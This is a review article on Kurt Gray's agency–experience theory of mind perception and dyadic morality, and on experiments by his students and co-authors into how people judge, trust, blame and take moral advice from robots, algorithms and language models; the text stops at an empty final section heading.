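# Kurt Gray's collaborators and students, and their influence on the psychology of human–AI interaction

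## The agency–experience framework and the researchers who applied it to machines

Kurt Gray is a social psychologist at Ohio State University who studies moral judgment and how people decide what has a mind. In 2007, while at Harvard, he, Heather Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey suggesting that people perceive minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, exercise self-control and act. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger, fear or joy. The agency–experience framework is the claim that people perceive minds along these dimensions and that each guides different moral judgments. Gray's students and co-authors, chiefly Yochanan Bigman, Danica Dillion, Chelsea Schein and Adam Waytz, later studied robots, algorithms and language models. Researchers in human–robot interaction, human–computer interaction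 and AI ethics also adopted the framework.

### Mind perception and the 2007 survey

Mind perception is the process by which people judge whether, and in what way, something has a mind. Nobody can observe another mind directly (philosophers call this the problem of other minds), so people go by looks and behaviour, and they often disagree. In *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), an interview for the Sentience Institute's podcast, Gray said that when his parents' two Akitas look at a wall, he sees dogs thinking about nothing, while his parents see animals that feel nostalgic or ponder the state of the government. A study of mind perception therefore measures the observer, and if someone ascribes pain to a robot, the study leaves open whether the robot feels anything.

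Before 2007, researchers generally assumed that things have more or less mind on a single scale. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this assumption with a website, the Mind Survey, where 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. The respondents averaged 30 years old, and the typical one was a white, unmarried, Christian woman with some college education who supported the US Democratic Party. Respondents compared 13 characters: a 7-week-old fetus, a 5-month-old infant, a 5-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, themselves, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot, Kismet.

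Each survey asked about only one thing, such as the capacity to feel pain, and presented the 13 characters in pairs. For each of the 78 possible pairs, the respondent marked on a five-point scale which character had more of the capacity. The surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. Because every question was a comparison, respondents judged whether Kismet feels more or less pain than a frog, not whether it feels pain at all. The scores are therefore relative, and a middling score for a robot does not mean that people credited it with a middling amount of mind.

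The researchers averaged the answers to give each character one score per capacity, producing a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. They then looked for capacities whose scores rise and fall together across the characters. If characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, one underlying dimension may account for both. To find such dimensions, Gray and colleagues used the principal components version of factor analysis, a family of statistical methods.

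In this kind of analysis, each capacity contributes a variance of 1, so the 18 capacities have a total variance of 18. A dimension's eigenvalue is the part of that total it accounts for. The largest eigenvalue was 15.85, or 88 percent of the total, and the next was 1.46, or 8 percent. (These add up to 96 percent; the paper gives 97.) No other dimension had an eigenvalue above 1, a common cut-off because a dimension below it accounts for less variance than a single capacity does.

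Gray and colleagues called the larger dimension Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They called the smaller one Agency, which included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, a combination that a single scale cannot represent.

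The 88 to 8 split could be read as support for a single scale, and later researchers did dispute the number of dimensions. The analysis also rests on only 13 averages, so one unusual character, such as God, can change the result substantially. And since most people answered about one capacity, the survey shows how people saw each character on average, but not how one person's beliefs about hunger, planning and pain are related.

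The better argument for keeping agency separate from experience comes from the personal judgments. Liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, and thinking that it has a soul all correlated with both dimensions (r = 0.38 to 0.72). The other two judgments each correlated mainly with one. When respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (r = 0.82) than with experience (r = 0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated much more strongly with experience (r = 0.85) than with agency (r = 0.26).

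The paper connects agency and experience to an old distinction in ethics, which it traces to Aristotle, between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent is someone or something whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible. A moral patient is one that others can wrong or help. Punishment presupposes someone responsible for what they did, and reluctance to harm presupposes someone who can be hurt. On this account, perceived agency makes a thing look like a moral agent, and perceived experience makes it look like a moral patient. An adult human is usually both. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), Gray, Liane Young and Waytz contrast a puppy, which people protect but do not blame for injustice, with a corporation, which people hold responsible but grant few rights.

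Asking whether people think a machine has a mind is therefore too coarse, because they might blame a robot without minding if someone breaks it, or the reverse. "Morality" is itself one of the seven capacities in the agency dimension, so some of the connection between agency and punishment is built into the measure. The findings are also correlational, so it would take an experiment to show that making a machine seem more capable of planning makes people blame it more.

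The dimensions may also be less independent in moral situations than they were in the survey. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) found across seven studies that people see those who do good or evil as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them, and see victims as less capable of doing either. In the interview, Gray called this a powerful tendency rather than a physical law, and gave the example of action heroes, whose stab wounds don't worry film audiences.

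### Dyadic morality

In 2012, Gray, Young and Waytz proposed that people understand every moral wrong through one mental template, in which an intentional agent makes a patient suffer. Part of their evidence came from a survey in which respondents with more autistic traits ascribed less agency to adults, and those with more psychopathic traits ascribed less experience to adults, children and animals. These results are consistent with a link between perceiving minds and judging acts, but they hardly establish that all of morality has one template, as several commentators pointed out at the time.

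Schein, then Gray's doctoral student, did much of the work to turn the proposal into a testable theory. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) concede that the earlier claims "outpaced the evidence" and set out a revised version. Dyadic morality is their theory that people judge an act immoral when they see an agent harming a vulnerable patient. Their opening example is a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. "Gish" is not a word, but readers condemn the man at once because they recognise the structure of the event without knowing what happened.

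In the 2018 version of the theory, people condemn an act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, arouses bad feeling, and seems harmful. Someone who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but the act doesn't seem truly immoral, which Schein and Gray attribute to the lack of perceived harm. They think perceived harm makes an act seem wrong, but also that an act that already seems wrong leads people to perceive a victim, a process they call dyadic completion.

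The main objection is that some wrongs seem to have no victim. People condemn consensual incest between adults, or private acts that strike them as impure, even when researchers describe the acts as harmless. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto defend a rival view, moral foundations theory, which holds that the mind is innately prepared for several kinds of moral concern, including purity. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they accused Gray and his colleagues of switching between the bold claim that all morality reduces to harm and the claim their experiments tested, that harm is central. Haidt and his co-authors already accepted the second claim for Western cultures. They also complained that Schein and Gray had used small samples (79 to 111 people) and had counted political moderates as conservatives, which would help to hide differences between left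 and right.

Schein and Gray reply that the researchers decided these acts were harmless. Participants see plenty of harm in them, especially when they have to answer quickly. The usual examples are also bizarre, so people may be condemning their weirdness. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), including Schein, criticize the concept of purity itself. They reviewed the papers on moral purity published from 1990 to 2019 and found about nine different meanings, from respecting God to not eating gross things. The main thing these meanings shared was that they were not obvious interpersonal harm. The researchers argue that such a loose category cannot name a distinct mechanism of moral judgment.

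It is a good argument against purity as a single mechanism, but it does less to show that harm explains all nine. Rottman and Young (2019) found that how much was done, and how often, affects people's judgments of harmful acts much more than their judgments of impure acts. This fits poorly with a theory in which condemnation rises with perceived harm, unless the harm people perceive in impure acts also depends little on quantity. The theory may also be hard to disprove, because Schein and Gray allow damage to include "spiritual defilement", and finding harm everywhere means less as more kinds of damage count as harm.

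Most research on machines does not depend on the bold claim. The 2007 correlations would hold even if purity had its own mechanism, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept dyadic completion, the tendency to fill in a missing villain or victim. That tendency is reason enough to study whom people blame when an algorithm causes damage.

### Gray's students and co-authors

Gray worked with Wegner at Harvard, where he earned his doctorate in 2010, and then built a lab at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It began as the Mind Perception and Morality Lab and is now the Deepest Beliefs Lab. He moved it to Ohio State in 2025, according to the lab's *News*.

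Schein was Gray's doctoral student at Chapel Hill from 2012 to 2018 and is now a lecturer in legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School. She contributed mainly to the moral theory, but also published with Gray in *Interaction Studies*. Bigman came to Chapel Hill as a postdoctoral fellow after a doctorate at the Hebrew University. *Machine Morality* (2020), a profile in Chapel Hill's magazine *Endeavors*, names Gray as his adviser and reports his view that people do not want machines to make moral decisions because machines lack a "complete mind". Bigman left for a second fellowship at Yale in 2020 and now teaches at the Hebrew University Business School. In April 2026 he and several co-authors argued in *Nature Reviews Psychology* that research on human–AI interaction needs a basis in psychological theory. According to the Hebrew University Business School's summary (2026), findings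 about trust in ChatGPT, for example, can go out of date with each new version if nobody has explained the mechanism behind them.

Dillion earned her doctorate at Chapel Hill and is now a postdoctoral researcher in Gray's lab at Ohio State and at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where she studies how AI systems model moral values. Some records, including the lab's older staff page, list her as Danica Wilbanks. Kai Chi Yam, of the National University of Singapore, has co-written papers with Gray but never belonged to the lab. Their papers are largely about robots at work, including robot supervisors and job insecurity caused by automation.

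Waytz, at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, is also a co-author and not a student, and he would have a place in this field had he never worked with Gray. In the year of the mind survey, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, published a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics, especially a humanlike mind, to something that is not human. Their question was when people do this, and they gave three conditions:

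- Elicited agent knowledge: what people know best is themselves and other humans, and they apply this knowledge to anything that brings it to mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper on human–robot interaction, lists a humanlike shape, voice and gestures among the triggers.
- Effectance motivation: people want to understand and predict what is around them, and treating a puzzling machine as if it had intentions is one way to do so.
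- Sociality motivation: people who lack a sense of connection to other humans are more likely to find humanlike company elsewhere.

The agency–experience framework distinguishes kinds of perceived mind but explains little about when or why people perceive one. Epley and colleagues explain why the same person might see a mind in a chatbot on a lonely evening but not the next morning. Later researchers who cite Waytz on humanlike machines are therefore often drawing on a theory that Gray did not help develop.

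### Machines as "agents of replacement"

Gray, Yam, Alexander Eng Zhen'An, Dillion (listed as Wilbanks in the preprint) and Waytz brought the two lines of work together in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2025 edition of the *Handbook of Social Psychology*. The part of the chapter on when people perceive human minds in machines covers human likeness, effectance and social connection, the three factors from 2007 under slightly different names.

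The chapter's own idea is that machines are "agents of replacement". People sort the agents around them into kinds, such as predators and prey or friends and foes. Machines differ from the other kinds because humans make them, mainly to replace other agents. Pulleys replaced construction workers, and tractors replaced oxen. Robots and AI now take over tasks that once required human thought, such as deciding on parole, and some that required feeling, such as comforting a patient.

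Gray and his co-authors expect people to feel threatened by this. They distinguish realistic threats to jobs and safety from symbolic threats to a group's values and identity. In a 2015 survey they cite, about 30 percent of Americans worried about robots replacing the workforce. The evidence on jobs was mixed. Spanish manufacturing firms that adopted robots increased net jobs by 10 percent, while another study found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.37 percent. All these figures predate the current language models, so they are a poor guide to how threatened people feel now, but they do show that people can fear being replaced without proof that it is happening.

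When a machine exists to stand in for a person, it is unclear whether to treat it as a mere device or as a substitute with whatever mind the original had. The chapter calls this a fundamental ambiguity and argues that it is most acute in a "questionable zone", where a machine is more humanlike than a simple thing but not enough to pass for a person. The chapter is a review, and it uses "replacement" more as a way to organise other people's findings than as a hypothesis to test. Examples of the ambiguity are easy to find. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that matched simple patterns and turned users' statements back into questions, and many users came away convinced that they had talked to a human being. In 2022 a Google engineer concluded that the chatbot he was working with must be sentient. Others around him were not convinced, and Google fired him.

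## Experiments on machines that make or advise on moral decisions

Gray's group has studied moral decisions by machines mostly with vignette experiments, in which participants judge short scenarios that differ in one detail, usually whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Because researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a reliable difference in judgments to the change of decision-maker. Establishing why people react to the change is harder, and the decisions did not affect the participants themselves.

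### The aversion and how far it extends

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) recruited people online in the United States and Canada. In the first study, 242 participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Some then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and others that an autonomous computer program would. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for that decider to make the decisions, whether it should be the one to do so, and whether they would forbid it. The permissibility score, which is the average of the three ratings with the last one reversed, was 2.80 for the program and 4.33 for the driver. This gap was 1.6 times the typical spread of answers within a group (Cohen's d = 1.60), and psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. Part of the gap may be a preference for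 the familiar, since people are used to human drivers.

In the second study, which was about parole, participants read about either CompNet, a government supercomputer, or a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Later studies used scenarios about surgery and a drone strike. In the surgery scenario, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5 percent chance of killing him. His parents cannot be reached, so either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

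| Decision | Machine | Human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| Surgery after which the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Surgery after which the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

Participants found HealthComp less acceptable than the doctor even when the child recovered (last row), which suggests that people don't object to machines only because they expect bad results. In another drone study, the strike either killed four children or killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. Success raised the ratings of both deciders, but the gap between them did not shrink significantly.

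However, people can't tell from one good outcome how often a machine gets such decisions right. Someone could be glad that the child recovered and still think the hospital took a foolish risk by letting a computer choose. The good-outcome studies therefore show that people don't object only to bad results, but they may still object because they doubt the machine's reliability.

### Is the lack of a mind the reason?

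Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a full mind, able both to think and to feel. Participants in the parole study rated CompNet lower than the committee on both agency, the ability to think (2.73 out of 5 against 3.88), and experience, the ability to feel (1.20 against 3.70). To connect these ratings with permissibility, the researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one measured variable could account for the effect of another.

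The test estimates how much changing the decider alters the mind ratings, and how much permissibility rises with those ratings when the decider is held constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the gap that perceived mind could explain. In the parole study, the indirect effects of agency and experience were both significant and together made up about 60 percent of the gap, leaving the rest unexplained.

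Only the first link is experimental. The second is a correlation, and the causation could be reversed, because people who dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its ability to think lower. In the drone study, participants credited the deciders with more mind when the strike succeeded than when it failed (2.89 against 2.56), although the scenarios described the deciders identically. This suggests that approval can raise mind ratings as well as result from them. The parole scenario also stated that the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony were important, which favours a decider that can feel.

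A better test is to change the perceived mind and see whether permissibility changes too. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp, either with an expressive voice that described itself as able to feel emotions or with a flat computer voice that described itself as having none. Participants rated the expressive version higher on experience (1.95 against 1.14), but not significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29).

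The mediation analysis nevertheless gave significant positive indirect effects through both agency and experience, but a negative direct effect cancelled them. Bigman and Gray suggest that the emotional machine gained acceptance by seeming to have more mind and lost it by being unnerving, as in the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if people who were already more favourable to HealthComp gave it higher scores on everything. Because the manipulation made no detectable difference, the significant indirect effects are weak evidence of causation.

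This failure doesn't refute the explanation either. Even the expressive machine scored below 2 out of 5 on experience, while participants in the other surgery studies gave Dr. Jones about 4, and perhaps no recording could make up that difference.

Expertise had a much bigger effect, at least in one format. In one experiment, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 percent chose it. HealthComp had no more of a mind in that scenario, so if people strictly required a full mind, most of them should have stayed with the doctor.

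In a second version, 482 people each judged one decider alone, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent. Expertise made no significant difference to their ratings of either the doctor or the machine. They rated the average doctor slightly above the expert machine (2.94 against 2.63), but the difference fell just short of significance. A success rate may mean little to people who see only one decider, even though all the participants had read that doctors average 75 percent. The two versions also asked different questions, and a person can pick the machine as the better option but still be uneasy about letting it decide.

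The most direct support for the explanation comes from an experiment that didn't involve a machine. Bigman and Gray described a human officer, Colonel Jones, as high or low in agency and high or low in experience, and 485 people judged whether he should decide on a drone strike. High agency raised permissibility from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So perceived mind probably affects who people think should make moral decisions. But people may also see an officer without compassion as callous or disturbed, and not see a computer without compassion that way.

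These studies make it plausible that a perceived lack of mind contributes to people's aversion to machines making moral decisions, but they don't show that it is the main cause. People seem to weigh this perceived lack against other things, including competence and who makes the final decision. Given three options for the surgery decision, 64 of 100 people chose the doctor advised by HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose HealthComp alone. Bigman and Gray note that they did not test decisions without moral content, so the aversion may not be specific to morality.

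### Discrimination and responsibility

A lack of feeling can also count in a machine's favour. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues note that algorithms could reduce inequalities in medicine if they are less biased than doctors. As the title indicates, people are more likely to prefer an algorithm when they feel threatened by inequality.

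Amazon developed a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues including Arnestad, Waytz and Gray, based its scenarios on this case. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave women lower ratings at the first stage.

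In the first study, participants rated the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice than the specialist (54 against 72 on a 100-point scale, d = 0.69). In the second, they were less outraged by its actions (61 against 73, d = 0.42). The researchers had first run the second study with 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage, then preregistered an increase to about 800. Effects in five replications covering race, age and gender discrimination ranged from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, and is probably the best guide to the general public.

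The proposed explanation is that people get angry at motives. A specialist who marks women down seems to dislike women, whereas an algorithm seems to have no attitude towards them. Perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage, but this was another mediation analysis, with the same weakness. The researchers measured perceived prejudice rather than agency or experience, so the result fits the agency–experience framework but doesn't test it closely.

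The gap was less clear when participants were asked about the company. Before hearing of any discrimination, they were already more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm (24 against 11). Afterwards the scores were 65 and 60, not a significant difference. Outrage rose less in the algorithm group, but it started higher. People can object to giving an algorithm the job and still react less strongly to what it does.

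A sample of 155 Norwegian technology workers were similarly less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated (d = 0.34). The difference was larger among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, so it is unlikely to come only from ignorance of how algorithms work. But the workers were no less likely to want an apology or an internal audit. In another study, participants were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

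A conference poster co-written by one of the same researchers reports a contrary result. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) describe four studies in which 1,252 people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who committed the same discriminatory act. So people don't always regard algorithms as free of motives, and their view may depend on how researchers present the case.

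Bigman, Waytz, Ron Alterovitz and Gray had discussed blame more generally in a 2019 review, *Holding Robots Responsible*. They predicted that people will hold a robot more responsible the more it seems aware of its situation, able to act intentionally and free to choose. They expected a humanlike appearance and the capacity to do harm to matter too. Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* links the question to public policy, since robots will injure more people as they become common. The hiring studies suggest a danger that people will excuse both the algorithm and the company, and so hold nobody responsible.

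In 2020 Bigman and Gray published a comment in *Nature* on the Moral Machine experiment, a website where millions of people had chosen whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Visitors had to choose between, for example, a younger and an older person. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating the two equally, most people chose it. Forcing a choice can show which way people lean, but it hides any preference for the car not to rank lives at all.

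### Machines as moral advisers

Earlier experiments had only described a machine, but language models let researchers study moral advice that people could read. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a human or GPT-4 had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones, which undergraduates had written.

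Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, only perceived nuance showed no significant difference.

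The raters did not know which advice came from the model, so its lack of a mind could hardly have lowered their ratings. Their ratings also do not establish that the advice was better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cautioned in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. He called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's. Fluent prose may also impress raters. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's advantage in their study to style.

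Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly answer both objections in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style to use, and their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Across all groups, raters who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 percent of choices. The experts preferred it in 55.5 percent, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

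*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants especially distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, such as sacrificing one person to save several, and they expected AI to give such advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

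The two findings are compatible because the participants knew different things and answered different questions. Dillion and colleagues asked for ratings of a text from an unknown source. Myers and Everett identified the adviser and asked whether people trusted it. Meincke and colleagues examined both situations in one experiment with 642 people:

- Asked in advance whom they would rather consult, participants chose AI for 27.4 percent of dilemmas.
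- With both pieces of advice in front of them, correctly labelled, they found the AI's more useful in 46.8 percent.
- With the labels removed, this rose to 53.7 percent.

The last two figures differ only in whether the advice was labeled with its source, and the labels lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points. The larger increase from 27.4 percent is harder to interpret, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, because the question changed from whom people would consult to which advice was more useful.

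People also follow moral advice from AI even when they distrust it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle as promised or to a stranger for $100 more. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that the adviser was a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the human as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to how much the advice swayed them. In a second study, 490 people first consulted a chatbot that was either helpful or absurd (it recommended daily interpretive dance for a problem with group work). They noticed the difference, but later advice from the absurd chatbot moved their judgments about as much as advice from the helpful one. A third study found that recommendations without reasons were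 as persuasive as well-argued ones, but ridiculous reasons could put people off.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same combination among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. The aversion that Bigman and Gray measured may therefore poorly predict how much machines influence people who consult them.

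Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4o, so the comparison with Appiah is out of date as a measure of AI advice. The effect of the label depends on people's attitudes and may change as they get used to asking chatbots for advice.

### Language models as substitutes for participants

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Niket Tandon, Yuling Gu and Gray had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings.

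Some of this agreement is easy to get, because if a set of scenarios runs from kindness to murder, anyone who can tell the two apart will produce a high correlation. The model's training data may also have included some of the scenarios or results. Dillion and colleagues advised using models only for certain topics, tasks and stages of research, such as testing materials before recruiting people. They warned that models mostly reflect English-speaking, Western populations and capture average judgments better than the variation between people.

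Later tests support that last warning. Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu (2024), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran GPT-3.5 through 14 studies from a large replication project. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight studies they could analyse. They could not analyse the other six because the model gave almost the same answer every time. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, object to using correlation as the measure, because two sets of ratings can rise and fall together even if one is consistently harsher.

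The missing variation is a serious problem for research on mind perception, because much of what researchers want to explain is why one person sees a mind where another does not.

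## How research on robots, agents and chatbots took up the two dimensions

In the experiments on moral decisions, most participants only read about a machine. Researchers in human–robot and human–computer interaction have also had people look at robots, sit in a simulated car and play games for money with computer programs. These researchers study whether people trust a machine, find it creepy, share money with it or want its company.

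### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had an autonomous car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The rest had the same autonomous car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice, which delivered nearly the same script as the experimenter.

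The 100 participants drove for about six minutes and then rated the car. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them. The researchers measured the change in each driver's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled they looked.

Participants credited Iris with more mind than the unnamed autonomous car (7.30 out of 10 against 5.86), and the ordinary car with much less (2.63). They also trusted Iris more than the unnamed car on the overall measure (d = 0.48), mainly because their physical reactions to the crash were calmer (d = 0.68). Their stated trust was not significantly higher. Drivers with Iris also put less blame on the car and its makers (d = 0.44), but the other driver was plainly at fault, and people might react differently to a crash that Iris caused.

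Because the name, gender and voice changed together, the experiment can't show which of them calmed people. It also can't separate agency from experience, because Waytz and colleagues averaged four ratings into one score: how intelligent the car was, and how well it could "feel" its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Most of these ratings concern agency, and even "feel" here is closer to sensing traffic than to having emotions.

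### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and liking drops sharply. Some researchers think such robots remind people of death, and others blame abnormal facial features. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike face leads people to see feelings in a machine they expect to have none.

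They first showed 120 people a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot, filmed either from the front or from behind, where only its wiring was visible. People who saw the face were more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale) and ascribed more experience to the robot (1.71 against 1.30), but no more agency. The next two experiments used written descriptions instead of the robot. In one, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was only powerful, could also plan and control itself, or could also feel hunger and fear. In the other, 44 people read about a man who was normal, could not plan, or could not feel.

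| Average unease, from 1 to 5 | Ordinary | Agency changed | Experience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer that gains a capacity | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man who lacks a capacity | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

Changing experience made people uneasy in both cases, but changing agency made no significant difference. This supports the idea that people are disturbed when something has feelings it shouldn't have, or lacks feelings it should have.

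Gray and Wegner also tested whether a hungry computer is simply a stranger idea than a computer that plans. They asked 28 other people how well various mental terms describe computers and humans. Terms for agency and terms for experience both fitted humans better, by about the same margin. This makes strangeness a less likely explanation, but it also raises doubts about the claim that people think machines lack feeling in particular. Gray and Wegner distinguish such explicit ratings from deeper emotional expectations, which may be right but makes the claim harder to test. They also accept that they used few stimuli and that the uncanny valley has several causes. Monkeys also react badly to almost-real faces, and views about robots presumably don't explain their reaction.

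Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) tested the idea independently in four online vignette experiments. Participants found robots described as able to feel eerier than robots described as able to plan and control themselves, as Gray and Wegner would predict. But they also found the robots that could plan eerier than robots that were only tools, so agency seems to contribute as well.

In *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, Schein and Gray (2015) showed 110 people a photograph of a man with his eyes cut out, with his nose cut out, or intact. The eyeless face was the most unsettling and seemed the least able to feel pain and fear. Because the face was human, the result bears on robots only indirectly. *When your boss is a robot*, a 2022 study by Yam and colleagues on the Kurt Gray Lab's list of papers, found that workers are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human,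 so a humanlike design that helps in a car may do harm in a robot supervisor.

### Sharing money with bots

In *Perception of Experience Influences Altruism and Perception of Agency Influences Trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) measured behaviour with real money. Gray co-authored the paper with a team at New York University Abu Dhabi. The researchers made five series of faces, each running from mechanical to human, and had 1,000 people rate them. They chose the series with the deepest uncanny valley, a set of six faces.

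Next, 730 people played two games with bots, each represented by one of the six faces. In the dictator game, which measures altruism, the player receives money and decides how much to give to the bot. In the trust game, which measures trust, the amount the player sends triples, and the bot decides how much to return. Participants' pay depended on what they earned in the games, so generosity cost them money. Afterwards they rated each face for agency and experience.

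Participants gave more in the dictator game to faces that seemed more able to feel, and perceived experience accounted for 91 percent of the variance (adjusted R²). In the trust game, perceived agency accounted for 65 percent. Both regressions evidently used only six data points, the average for each face, which would help explain why the percentages are so high for psychology. Oudah and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.002 for the dictator game, which is what an adjusted R² of 91 percent gives with six points. It would have been far smaller with the more than 4,000 individual decisions in each game.

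The percentages therefore describe differences between six averages. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between people, so the results don't mean that someone's belief about a bot's feelings explains 91 percent of that person's generosity. The six averages also can't show what caused the differences in giving. Perceived experience was almost perfectly correlated with how human the face looked (r = 0.99), so human-likeness would have predicted giving about as well. Oudah and colleagues acknowledge that attractiveness might have too.

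They therefore ran another experiment, in which 150 new participants read that a robot could or could not feel pain, and that it could or could not plan and exercise self-control. The descriptions covered all four combinations, and the researchers repeated the experiment with two different faces. Participants gave more to robots that could feel and placed more trust in robots that could plan, and each effect held whether or not the robot had the other ability. The face made no significant difference.

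This is much better evidence than the regressions because the descriptions varied each capacity separately. Oudah and colleagues conclude that different dimensions of perceived mind lead to different kinds of social behaviour, which they call the "specificity of mind" hypothesis. The descriptions were blunt, though, so a participant who reads that a robot can feel pain and then decides how much to give it may guess what the researchers expect.

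The six faces also count against the 2012 explanation of the uncanny valley. People thought the most humanlike faces were the most able to feel, yet found them the most pleasant. If perceived experience alone made robots unnerving, those faces should have been the most unnerving. One could reply that they no longer looked like machines and so violated no expectation. Perceived experience was much higher for the uncanny face than for the previous face in the series, while perceived agency was slightly lower, so Oudah and colleagues suggest that agency may play a part. That suggestion depends on a single face, in a series that the researchers had chosen for its deep valley.

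### Bargaining with agents and judging their mistakes

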